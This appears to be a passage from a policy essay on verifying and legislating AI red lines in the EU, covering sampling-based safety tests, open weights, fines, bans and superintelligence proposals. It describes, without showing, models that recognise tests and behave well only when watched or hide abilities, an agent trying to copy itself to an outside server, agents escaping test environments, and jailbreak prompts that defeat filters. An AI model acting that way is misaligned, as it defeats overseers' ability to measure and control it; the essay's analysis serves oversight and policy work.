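The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each has a probability that depends on the causes before it. It can include defences as well as attackers, and it gives the probability that harm will exceed a chosen limit. A regulator could order an audit or a pause when that probability got too high. The standard version handles feedback poorly, such as when attackers change tactics after defenders respond.

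Both methods need data. Cybercrime has incident reports, but they rarely record what the AI contributed, and a baseline without AI is getting harder to establish as more criminals use it. Engineered pandemics have almost no history, so the estimates would come mostly from careful guesses by experts. A common numerical threshold therefore looks feasible for cyberattacks but much less so for engineered pandemics, the danger campaigners fear most.

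Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. It admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would decide these questions. Replacing the company's judgement with a third party's would be an improvement, but it would not by itself produce a red line that developers could read in advance.

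### Proof before release

The most demanding proposal, modelled on nuclear regulation, would require developers to prove before release that their systems will stay within every red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* points out that a nuclear operator must show an extremely low probability of failure before starting a reactor, even if nobody yet knows how to build one that safe. The required level of safety depends on what people need to be protected from, and developers are responsible for finding a way to meet it.

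Nuclear engineers can produce such proofs because they can analyse a reactor part by part. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If nothing can disable both at once, the chance that neither starts is one in a million. Jackson and colleagues trace this method to an American reactor study of 1975, which combined the probabilities of many small failures into an estimate for the whole plant. The method assumes that engineers can list the ways the system might fail. Such a list is hard to make for a language model, which has no comparable parts and answers open-ended requests from anybody. A second model that checks its answers may well miss the same errors.

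The essay considers whether developers of current language models could show that their systems will not cross a given line, and concludes that "probably they cannot". One reason is that nobody can reliably trace why such a model produces a particular output. The essay also predicts that a successful analysis would show that the model does cross the line, because it has learned to imitate people, and people deceive each other and try to preserve themselves.

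Taken literally, the proposal would keep today's language models off the market until someone invented a kind of AI whose behaviour developers could verify. Its advocates accept this and want developers to invest in new designs. Legislators should know that they would be choosing this, because "developers must prove safety" sounds like a paperwork requirement.

Developers currently produce a weaker kind of safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases one on claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that the company would probably contain the harm from the misalignment it knows about. It also includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Outsiders can usefully challenge each claim separately,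 but "very unlikely" could mean one chance in 50 or one in 5,000, and a regulator comparing two companies would need to know which.

### Three million clean trials

If nobody can prove from a system's design that it is safe, a regulator could use sampling instead. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that an authority first set an acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the system's true failure rate, without anyone examining its internals.

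The simplest case is a system that never fails in the test. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each request, and the tester makes *n* independent requests. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a limit with 95% confidence, the tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

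Three million trials are affordable for a chatbot. At one cent per question and answer, they cost $30,000, plus the cost of judging the answers. Agents are much more expensive to test. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on the UK institute's hardest network cost $50, so three million similar runs would cost $150 million.

Sampling falls far short of the standards people accept in other fields, such as aviation. Levy and Perl note that a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion operating hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft makers meet the standard by analysing the design, which language models don't allow.

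### Attackers and models that notice the test

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the trials resemble real use and are independent of each other. Misuse breaks the first condition. For example, a strange sequence of words might make a model answer anything, but turn up by chance only once in a trillion requests. Three million random trials would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who searches for it can find it, use it every time and post it online. The measured failure rate would be below one in a million, even though the model would fail almost every time for anyone who used the posted sequence.

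Levy and Perl say that their method treats failures as natural accidents and makes no claim about deliberate attacks. It suits the automatic braking system they demonstrate it on, where hazards such as fog arise by chance, but not a ban on helping terrorists, who would deliberately look for ways around the safeguards.

The trials may also not be independent. A tester might write 3,000 dangerous questions and have software reword each of them 1,000 times. If the tester learns nothing new from the rewordings, there are only 3,000 independent trials, and the limit is one in 1,000. The rewordings probably do add some information, because Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes of wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. The evidence is therefore equivalent to somewhere between 3,000 and 3 million independent trials, but nobody can say exactly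 where. This sensitivity to wording is also a reason to distrust any certificate based on a fixed set of questions.

The evidence is weaker still if the model can recognise tests and behaves well whenever it suspects one. If it recognises 99% of the three million trials, only the remaining 30,000 are evidence of how it behaves with real users, so the limit rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, no number of trials can show how it behaves elsewhere. The tester usually cannot tell how many trials the model recognised.

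Anthropic warns that its models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and its risk report lists as a limitation that they may already notice tests more often than the company believes. When OpenAI suspects that a model is hiding its abilities, it plans either to find a way around the problem or to assume a cautious upper estimate of those abilities. A law could adopt the second rule, so that doubts about the test would count against the developer.

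An authority can prove a breach more easily than it can rule one out. One convincing demonstration that somebody else can repeat is enough to show that a system can help with a weapon, whereas even millions of trials cannot fully establish that it never does. The 2026 ban on nudifiers relies on this kind of evidence, because its test is whether the prohibited result is reproducible. A capability ban written the same way would miss some dangerous systems because nobody had found the right prompt, but it would not require proof that a system never helps with a weapon, which nobody can supply.

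### Who gets to look

An outside evaluator needs access to the model with its safeguards off and to records of its reasoning, as well as enough time and the freedom to publish. Evaluators seldom get all of these. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had neither much time nor full freedom to publish. A law could guarantee access, as the AI Act does for the most capable models, but the enforcing authority would also need staff with the skills to use it.

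Testing can itself be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models got into real computer systems during cyber tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but an outside firm had set up the test environment incorrectly. A law that required more such tests would have to set security standards for the people who run them, or it would cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

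No test before release finds everything, so authorities also need reports of incidents after release. Schwab and colleagues found that the jurisdictions they studied generally impose no duty to report near misses and have no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. An agent that tried to copy itself to an outside server and failed because the password had expired would be a near miss. Ten such reports from ten companies would be a strong warning, but under most current rules nobody would receive them.

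Monitoring computing power avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Training a leading model uses thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity for weeks, which is hard to hide. If chip sellers and data centres reported their largest customers, an authority could learn of a training run before it finished and arrange to test the resulting model. The Beijing scientists' proposal to register large training runs relies on this kind of monitoring.

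But computing power is only a rough guide to capability, and the legal thresholds differ. California's law applies above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The thresholds also become outdated quickly. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need only a tenth of that in a little over three years, which would put it below both thresholds. Monitoring is also much less useful after training, because a single copy can run on a few chips that look like anyone else's. An authority can use monitoring to decide whom to inspect, but inspectors still have to find the capability.

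### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, and Google notes in its framework that whoever has them may be able to remove the safeguards. Someone who steals the weights has the same access, which is why all three companies' frameworks include measures to secure them.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can block a jailbreak within days of its discovery, close an attacker's account and, if an authority orders it, switch the model off. None of these measures works on copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A regulator can therefore enforce the line only before publication, and has to judge the model as it would be without safeguards. It also has to leave a margin, because users may later find better tools and training methods that bring out abilities the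 test missed.

Short of banning open models, legislators could require a developer to offer a model through its own servers for six months before publishing the weights, so that problems can surface first. They could also ask developers to leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder for a user to undo than a model's trained refusals, though not impossible. Both measures would burden developers of open models more than their closed competitors, and neither would bind a developer in a country without such a law. If that developer put its model online, a European authority could order websites to remove the files, but it would probably have as little success as GitHub had with ARTEX.

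Google reserves the option to publish model weights if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks. One benefit is that outside researchers can test an open model for as long as they like without the developer's permission. This makes open models the easiest to check, but an authority can do very little if a check finds a forbidden capability after publication.

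## Whether binding prohibitions should go further

A capability ban may be worth having even if regulators can only partly verify compliance. Whether the EU should pass one is part of a wider dispute about how strictly to regulate AI, which the European Parliament debated in Strasbourg on 22 October 2026. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that members broadly agreed on more international cooperation but disagreed about rules within the EU. Greens and Socialists wanted tighter control of the largest developers. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments, accused them of living on a "different planet".

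### Harm that a fine cannot undo

Advocates of new prohibitions first point to permanent harms. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that fines, liability and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control.

A fine might not deter a company from releasing a dangerous model. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion can earn an extra €1 billion by releasing a model before fixing its safeguards. The early release carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost society €1 trillion, so the expected damage is €10 billion. But the highest possible fine, even under Article 5, is €700 million, so the expected fine is €7 million. A company that cared only about money would release the model. Raising the fine would hardly help, because nobody can collect more than the company is worth. If it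 is worth €50 billion, its expected loss is at most €500 million, which is still less than the €1 billion it would gain.

Defenders of the present law can reply that authorities would enforce a new prohibition with fines too. The calculation changes only if somebody checks the model before release, and Article 55 already requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks without waiting for harm to occur. The World Economic Forum likewise expects limits on AI behaviour to combine design requirements beforehand with penalties afterwards, depending on how severe the harm is and whether it can feasibly be prevented.

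This is a good reply because, in the example, an authority that blocks the release takes away the extra €1 billion, which deters far better than a small chance of a fine. Irreversible harm is therefore a strong reason to give somebody outside the company the power to stop a release, but a weaker reason to prefer a ban to a strict duty enforced by an inspector.

### Competition and companies' own promises

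The same essay warns of a "race to the bottom", in which competition rewards speed over safety. Suppose two developers have equally good models and both need three more months to make them safe. If both wait, or both launch now, each earns €500 million. If only one waits, it earns €200 million and its rival earns €800 million. Each earns more by launching now, whatever the other does. If a law made both wait, each would still earn €500 million, which may be why some developers say they would welcome common rules.

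The argument works only if the law binds every competitor. The AI Act binds anyone who sells in the EU, wherever they are based, so it can equalise conditions in the European market but not elsewhere. Any common minimum standard would also solve the problem, including a fixed threshold that isn't labelled a ban.

Critics also complain that the present duties depend too much on what developers say about themselves. In September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing the development of the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She was echoing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had published warnings about the risks. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, told the Parliament that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", and cited former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who had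 warned that financial incentives lead companies to avoid oversight. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, also rejected self-regulation.

Many duties in the Act depend on "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a phrase that companies and regulators can interpret very differently. The Elcano Royal Institute gives the example of a lawsuit over self-harm, in which OpenAI argued that using ChatGPT in this way was misuse and so not its responsibility. A company that takes the same view of weapons could test for less than the legislators intended.

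Some experts would build on companies' promises rather than replace them. Participants at the Athens Roundtable suggested that regulators measure whether companies keep to their own safety frameworks, according to The Future Society. They also proposed that developers make tamper-proof statements before release about what their systems can do and how they are restricted. Both ideas would expose broken promises but not weak ones. The company that promised least would find it easiest to comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown this year that a company can rewrite its framework. Geese and Agius Saliba are therefore right that the limit has to come from outside the companies.

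### Whether a ban gives companies certainty

Supporters of regulation often say that clear rules help business. The 2025 position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* lists legal certainty, consumer trust and ethical competitiveness among the advantages of regulation like the AI Act. A ban seems to be the clearest kind of rule, because a developer that knows a product is illegal can avoid spending money on it.

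Experience with the Act gives reason to doubt that binding prohibitions should go further. Clarke (2026), in *An Evaluation of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, finds many ambiguities and exceptions that are likely to undermine attempts to comply. The Act has about 90,000 words, and the Commission's guidance on just the first provisions to take effect, which include the prohibitions, adds another 60,000. Herbosch (2026) warns that both sweeping regulation and leaving AI unregulated can reduce certainty for everyone.

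A ban can be as vague as any other rule, so it provides certainty only if it is worded precisely. The 2026 ban on nudifiers requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and a company cannot be sure what those are until an authority or a court decides. The threshold of 10^25 operations is a crude measure of danger, but an engineer can calculate whether a model has passed it. The argument from certainty therefore supports numerical thresholds more strongly than adding prohibitions to Article 5.

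### Other laws and too little experience

Opponents of extending the prohibitions can point to the European Commission, which judged in its first yearly review that other EU laws seemed to cover AI-assisted malware well enough. According to Elcano, the Act's drafters also wanted to avoid banning the same conduct twice.

The Commission weakened this argument in the same review. It acknowledged that other laws "inevitably approach issues from different angles" and are enforced by different means, so they might not sufficiently address the risks of some unacceptable AI practices. Elcano adds that AI makes malicious acts easier and more tempting, so prosecution is less of a deterrent, especially to a terrorist who expects to die in the attack.

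Bombing is a crime in every member state, but EU law also restricts sales to the public of certain chemicals that can be made into explosives. By the same reasoning, criminal laws against biological weapons are not a reason to reject a rule for companies whose models would help someone make one. The case for relying on other laws is stronger for ordinary fraud and hacking, where the police can often find the offender and a court can order compensation.

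The second objection, which most member states raised during that review, is that the EU has too little experience with the bans it already has. The Commission added that a more substantive evaluation would be possible only after the bans had applied for at least a year. By then they had already applied for more than fifteen months, but the rules for enforcing them were not yet in place. If the year is counted from the start of enforcement, it ends in August 2027.

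One reason to delay a capability ban is that the most promising model for it, the safeguards test in the nudifier ban, has applied for only three days. If legislators copied the test now and a court later found its wording defective, both laws would have the same defect.

But AI capabilities can change a lot in a year. In less than eight months, the UK's AI Security Institute went from reporting the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network to reporting that models had beaten its hardest one. Legislators also added the nudifier ban before authorities had any experience of enforcing the older bans. Negotiations are unlikely to be quick, so it would make more sense to start drafting now and use what authorities learn in the meantime.

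### Medical research, security work and rules that age

A broad ban would also stop useful work. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, and its co-signatories warned that the nudifier ban could affect research, security testing and tools with both good and bad uses. This objection is stronger for biology and hacking, where honest and malicious users ask many of the same questions.

Suppose people ask a model a million questions about viruses in a year, and 100 of them come from would-be attackers. A filter that stops 99 of those and wrongly refuses 2% of the others would turn away about 20,000 legitimate questions, or roughly 200 for every dangerous one it stops. Some would come from students who can look elsewhere, but others would come from people working on vaccines.

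The best answer is to make the rule depend on who is asking. The rule proposed in the essay on the OECD's site would forbid giving an "unauthorised" user "detailed, actionable assistance" with biological weapons, so a laboratory that had proved its identity and purpose could get help that the public could not. This would be a nuisance for small laboratories and independent researchers, who find it harder to prove who they are. It would still be much better than forbidding anyone to build the capability, and the objection is close to decisive against such a ban.

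Fixed rules also go out of date. Participants at the Athens Roundtable pointed out that companies already use AI to improve AI, and that any red line on this will look arbitrary because the progress is gradual.

Drafters of other laws have dealt with this problem by separating the prohibition from the details. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, and keeps separate lists of the chemicals that inspectors watch most closely. Its members added the Novichok nerve agents to those lists in 2019 without rewriting the ban. An AI law could likewise forbid substantial help with biological weapons and leave the choice of test to an annex that the Commission can update.

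The Commission may be slow to make some of these updates, however. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission planned to review the computing threshold in 2026 but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Those criteria help to determine which models count as dangerous on grounds other than computing power, so delaying them would leave the law more dependent on a computing threshold that quickly becomes outdated.

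### The cost to Europe

Kokalari objected that her opponents demand more regulation while European developers fall behind their American and Chinese competitors. According to Elcano, private investment in American AI reached nearly $110 billion in 2024, more than five times the European total.

That gap also weakens her argument as an objection to capability bans. Most leading developers are based outside Europe, as sceptics of von der Leyen's plans noted in Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), so a rule for the most capable models would directly restrict few European companies, with France's Mistral the obvious exception. The European Commission (2025) attributed the risk of rising compliance costs under the Act to late technical standards, late guidance and slow appointment of authorities. A short ban depends much less on standards, guidance and authorities than the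 rules for high-risk systems do.

A more serious concern is that users could lose access to AI services. Participants at the Athens Roundtable expected companies to threaten to withdraw their services from places with strict red lines. If a company withdrew, European hospitals and software firms would lose a tool that their competitors abroad still had. A developer would be unlikely to give up the European market over a narrow rule on weapons, especially if it already applied similar filters everywhere, but it might well leave over a vague rule that exposed it to fines of 7% of turnover for conduct it could not predict.

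Supporters of red lines also expect them to help the industry in the long run, because people will use AI more if they trust it and a disaster could block progress for generations. The history of nuclear power gives this some support. Italy closed its remaining nuclear plants after the Chernobyl accident, though none used the Soviet design. In the debate, Lagodinsky answered Kokalari by pointing to reports of AI agents escaping their test environments and to AI's growing hacking abilities.

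### Closing the existing exceptions first

EDRi and the eight organisations that signed its paper, including Amnesty International and Access Now, have other priorities. They want legislators to address the gaps on exports and on emotion recognition by police and border agencies, as well as the use of emotion recognition at work for "health and safety" reasons, which they consider opaque.

The groups object to what they see as a "selective recognition of harms", in which legislators ban practices whose victims attract political and media attention but not practices that harm others. Article 5 now protects a woman whose colleague has made a fake nude picture of her, but not an asylum seeker whom a border official disbelieves because software misread her nervousness as deceit.

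The Commission relied on the high-risk rules when it declined to propose a ban on such software. EDRi points out that those rules will now apply only from 2 December 2027, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for public authorities, so the asylum seeker may wait years for the rules' protection.

Legislators have strong reason to address these gaps. The harm is happening now, so the case for acting does not depend on forecasts about future AI. The technique is easy to name, and an authority can find out whether a border agency uses it without extensive testing. However, a ban on emotion recognition at borders would do nothing about a model that helps to make a virus, which could harm far more people.

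Parliament and the Council could adopt both kinds of ban in one amendment, but in practice they might have to choose. Interior ministries would resist limits on police and border agencies, AI companies and their customers would resist limits on models, and their combined opposition might defeat an amendment that included both.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Other campaigners think the usual list of red lines is too short. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the former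 Trump adviser Steve Bannon among the signatories, so the support is politically broad. The institute has since counted 71,390 signatures.

In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Several people, including Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed both this statement and the *Global Call*, but the two proposals differ. Suppose a developer used human engineers to build a system that surpassed everyone at science, refused to help with weapons and always allowed people to shut it down. That system could comply with every example on the campaign's list, but the Statement's prohibition would still block its development until scientists and the public had accepted it.

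Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. That description fits the first condition but not the second, because the public could still reject superintelligence despite good evidence that it was safe, for example because people feared for their jobs.

In an American poll that the institute published with the Statement, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the present unregulated development. The poll does not support the conclusion of the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because the 95% includes anyone who is undecided or who wants light regulation and fast progress. The relevant figure is 64%, which is still a clear majority.

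The Statement does not explain how to enforce the prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes one way. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing models.

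The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 operations, ten times the proposed limit. A model too small for the EU's special duties could be illegal to train under this plan. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They also say bans are not usually the best response to dangerous technologies, but they consider superintelligence uniquely dangerous.

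Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 British lawmakers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister in September to support a bill that would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes its red lines as the "lowest common denominator" for agreement between states, and a shorter list is surely easier to negotiate. The choice between specific red lines and the Statement's wider ban depends largely on whether the red lines would still work for a system much cleverer than its testers. If such a system could hide its abilities, inspectors could not tell whether it would cross a line, and the only reliable rule would be a ban on building it. If testing keeps up, the wider ban would give up a great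 deal of good science and medicine for little extra safety. Nobody can settle this today, but testers already have trouble with models that recognise tests, which is a point in the Statement's favour.

### Four options for the EU

The EU could keep the present duties, write fixed thresholds into them, add a ban to Article 5 or pass a separate law.

| Option | What has to happen first | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | What it covers | Usual maximum fine |
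|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present duties | Nothing | The company, unless the Commission objects | General-purpose models with systemic risk | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Fixed thresholds in Article 55 | An amendment | Legislators, or the Commission if they let it set the numbers | The same models | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| A new ban in Article 5 | An amendment | Legislators, then authorities and courts | AI systems of any size, once released or in use | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
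| A separate law | A new proposal | Whoever the law names | Whatever the law names, including work in laboratories | Whatever the law sets |

The Commission could still act if the present duties were kept, because it has yet to use most of its powers. Fixed thresholds would replace each company's own definition of acceptable risk with a common one. Participants at the Athens Roundtable suggested a similar approach, with tighter restrictions that would start automatically once a model reached a specified capability.

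A separate law offers the most freedom. Axel Voss, a German conservative, has called for mandatory testing before release, incident reports and liability, though within an international inspection system. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI developers with the maker of an exploding phone charger, who has to pay for the damage. Benifei makes the related point that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating its victims.

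The EU recently failed to pass a law of this kind, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to claim compensation. The Commission withdrew the proposal, and Jozef Síkela, a member of the Commission, blamed "a big reluctance by the Council". If national governments would not accept easier compensation claims, they may well resist a law that requires a licence for every advanced model.

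### One model under the four options

Suppose an American developer with a turnover of €10 billion has trained a general-purpose model well above the EU's computing threshold. In a trial with a harmless virus, 30 of 100 beginners succeed with the model's help, compared with 6 of 100 using only the internet. The developer adds filters that stop 99.5% of dangerous requests. It wants to sell a chatbot in the EU in March and publish the model's weights in September.

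Under the present duties, the developer must assess the danger, reduce it and protect the model from theft. If it has signed the Code of Practice and set its own limit at 990, its filters pass and it can launch in March. The Commission may disagree, evaluate the model and request restrictions, but the chatbot stays on sale in the meantime. In September the developer would have to justify publishing a model that anyone can run without the filters. That would be difficult after such a trial, but the Act doesn't specify any result that would rule out publication.

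Now suppose the law sets a **fixed threshold** and requires filters that stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests in a standard test. The developer cannot launch in March, even if its own framework permits it, and neither can a rival with the same test result. If the law also requires a test without the filters, the developer cannot publish the weights either.

Even the stricter number would give limited protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, an attacker who rephrases a request 200 times has a 63% chance of getting through the original filters (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) and an 18% chance under the legal minimum (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). The law would do better to limit the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds, which would push developers to close an account after the first few suspicious requests. A smaller developer whose chatbot gave the same help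 after only 10^24 operations of training would have no obligation unless the Commission designated its model as a systemic risk.

If legislators added a ban to Article 5 and copied the safeguards test from the nudifier ban, the smaller developer would have to comply too. Both companies could launch in March if they judged their own safeguards adequate. If someone then posted a prompt that reliably produced the dangerous instructions, an authority would have good evidence against the provider, and the larger developer would risk a fine of up to €700 million instead of €300 million. But an attacker might already have used the prompt. Article 5 applies to AI systems, so a developer could argue that bare weights are only a model and fall outside the ban, unless the new text mentioned models.

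A ban on the capability with no safeguards test would keep the chatbot off the market in March, however good its filters were, and would also stop vaccine laboratories from using it.

**A separate law.** Legislators could require a public institute to test the model in February and license it only if the safeguards held. They could give approved laboratories access to the unfiltered version, forbid publication of the weights and make the developer compensate victims. They could also regulate the model while it was still in the developer's laboratory, which the other three options would do only weakly or not at all. But the AI Act took more than three years to pass. At that pace, a law proposed in early 2027 would not be enacted until 2030, long after this model had gone on sale.

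In this case, a fixed threshold and an Article 5 ban would make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The threshold would stop the large developer before release, while the ban would cover the smaller developer and any safeguards that fail after release. Both need the approval of Parliament and the Council, so legislators could put them in one amendment.

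## Where binding law could be made: the EU, a group of states or a treaty

The EU could amend the AI Act without any outside government's consent, and the new rules would bind American and Chinese developers who sell in Europe. But the rules would not protect Europeans from the use of models elsewhere. A dangerous virus made abroad with help from a chatbot that is illegal in the EU could still reach Europe. A red line set by the EU alone would therefore be effective only if developers also followed it outside Europe or other governments copied it.

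### Whether EU rules spread

After the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, many companies adopted its standards worldwide and many governments wrote similar laws, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI will be different. To comply with the GDPR, firms rebuilt their data storage and processing systems, and then had no reason to keep weaker ones for other markets. Once an AI model is built, its developer can sell it everywhere and vary only the accompanying documents, such as risk assessments, at little cost.

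They also report the opposing argument, that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so developers that have signed the Code will sell the European version everywhere if customising a model for each market costs too much.

Which argument is right depends on the measure. Suppose the EU requires a developer to write a safety report, leave dangerous virology papers out of its training data and filter dangerous requests. The report changes nothing outside Europe. Leaving out the papers affects users everywhere, because a separate model for other markets would need its own training run, which could cost hundreds of millions of euros. The filter is separate software, so the developer could easily switch it off for users outside the EU. It might still leave the filter on, since weakening it would save little money and could cause a scandal.

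Other legislators have copied less of the EU's approach to general-purpose models than of its approach to high-risk systems. South Korea has come closest, with a law that imposes duties for very large models. But its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside the Korean category. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with binding duties for developers, but none has passed. Two experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect Chile's bill to advance in its present form.

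Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, doubts the strategy of using the laws of "middle powers", meaning countries without a leading AI developer, to restrain American companies. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed its law and that enforcement against the biggest developers is politically fragile. He also argues that no international agreement can bind a US government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Technology rules used to spread across borders when few politicians cared about them, and he thinks that time is over. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people deploy AI.

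The delays he describes affected the high-risk duties more than the rules for the most capable models, which the Commission has been enforcing since August. His argument is stronger for the United States. But his advice poorly suits the worst dangers. Controlling which chatbots a country's hospitals buy will not stop a terrorist abroad from using an unsafe one. Most of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied already concentrate on deployment, and as a result they have very little law on dangerous capabilities.

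### What twenty jurisdictions already prohibit

If EU rules do not spread by themselves, negotiators will have to build on other countries' own laws and policies. Schwab and colleagues provide the best record of these. They searched the laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the UK, for provisions on general-purpose AI. They left out the United States, China and anything on defence or national security.

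They found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern what people do with AI, 24 concern what an AI system can do, and 13 forbid a harmful result whatever its cause. About half of the prohibitions on uses are binding law, compared with about a fifth (roughly five) of those on capabilities. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 capability prohibitions, and all three mostly write "should" rather than "must".

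Only one of the 127 concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. Several address loss of control, but in wordings that have little in common:

- Emirati ethics texts rule out AI that hurts or deceives people autonomously.
- The Australian state of New South Wales limits self-replication and expects a real-time kill switch.
- India's guidelines want a human to approve critical actions.
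- The EU's Code of Practice tells a company not to proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable.

Suppose an agent copies itself onto fifty servers with a manager's approval and harms nobody. That seems to comply with the Indian and Emirati texts but might breach the limit in New South Wales. Whether it complies with the Code depends on criteria that the developer wrote.

A ban also needs someone to notice when a developer breaks it. About 71 of the prohibitions (56%) name no means of detecting a breach. Most of the other 56 rely on the regulated party to monitor itself or do not specify who should monitor it, and only about eight name an outside monitor. Absolute bans most often lack a means of detection (27 of 39). Many of these are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints and ordinary police work. That can work for a fake nude picture, because the victim can complain,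 but a model that could help someone make a virus has no victim until someone uses it.

These counts give a sentence in an ethics charter the same weight as an article of the AI Act. They also understate what the EU does about weapons, because the EU relies on duties to assess and reduce the risk instead of a ban. One of the researchers works for The Future Society, which helps to run the *Global Call*, but the findings do little to help the campaign's case.

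### What this means for negotiators

For many uses of AI, negotiators could start from existing bans. A treaty on AI-generated child abuse material, for example, would require most governments to amend a criminal law they already have. For dangerous capabilities, negotiators would have to write nearly everything from scratch, because none of the 127 prohibitions defines the level of capability at which it applies. The easiest treaty to write would therefore add the least to existing law. If negotiators have time for only one new prohibition, it should probably cover substantial help with biological weapons, even though that would be harder to draft.

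Negotiators would also have to choose a legal form. Schwab and colleagues found that Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore use only absolute bans in their own instruments, while about 90% of the EU's prohibitions are conditional. A treaty that forbade a capability "under any circumstances" would be hard to combine with an EU rule that permits a system with adequate safeguards. Negotiators could avoid this conflict by agreeing on a result, such as no public access to detailed help with biological weapons, and letting each state choose how to achieve it.

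The choice of subjects could also cause problems. The six domains on which the *Global Call* reports agreement at its workshops cover 43% of the 127 prohibitions. Eight of the EU's own prohibitions, including those on scraping facial images and live biometric identification, fall outside those domains. The EU would be negotiating over a list that omits much of its own binding law, and European governments would have to explain to rights groups why the treaty left those prohibitions out.

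Some useful work does not need a treaty. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on the results. Britain could give its AI Security Institute the power to block a release without waiting for other countries to agree on a definition. If several countries did this, a later treaty could rely on their inspectors, which seems more promising than creating a global inspectorate in one step.

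### International talks by December 2026

One binding international treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but the treaty itself bans none. It does not cover national defence, and each government can choose how to apply the treaty's principles to private companies.

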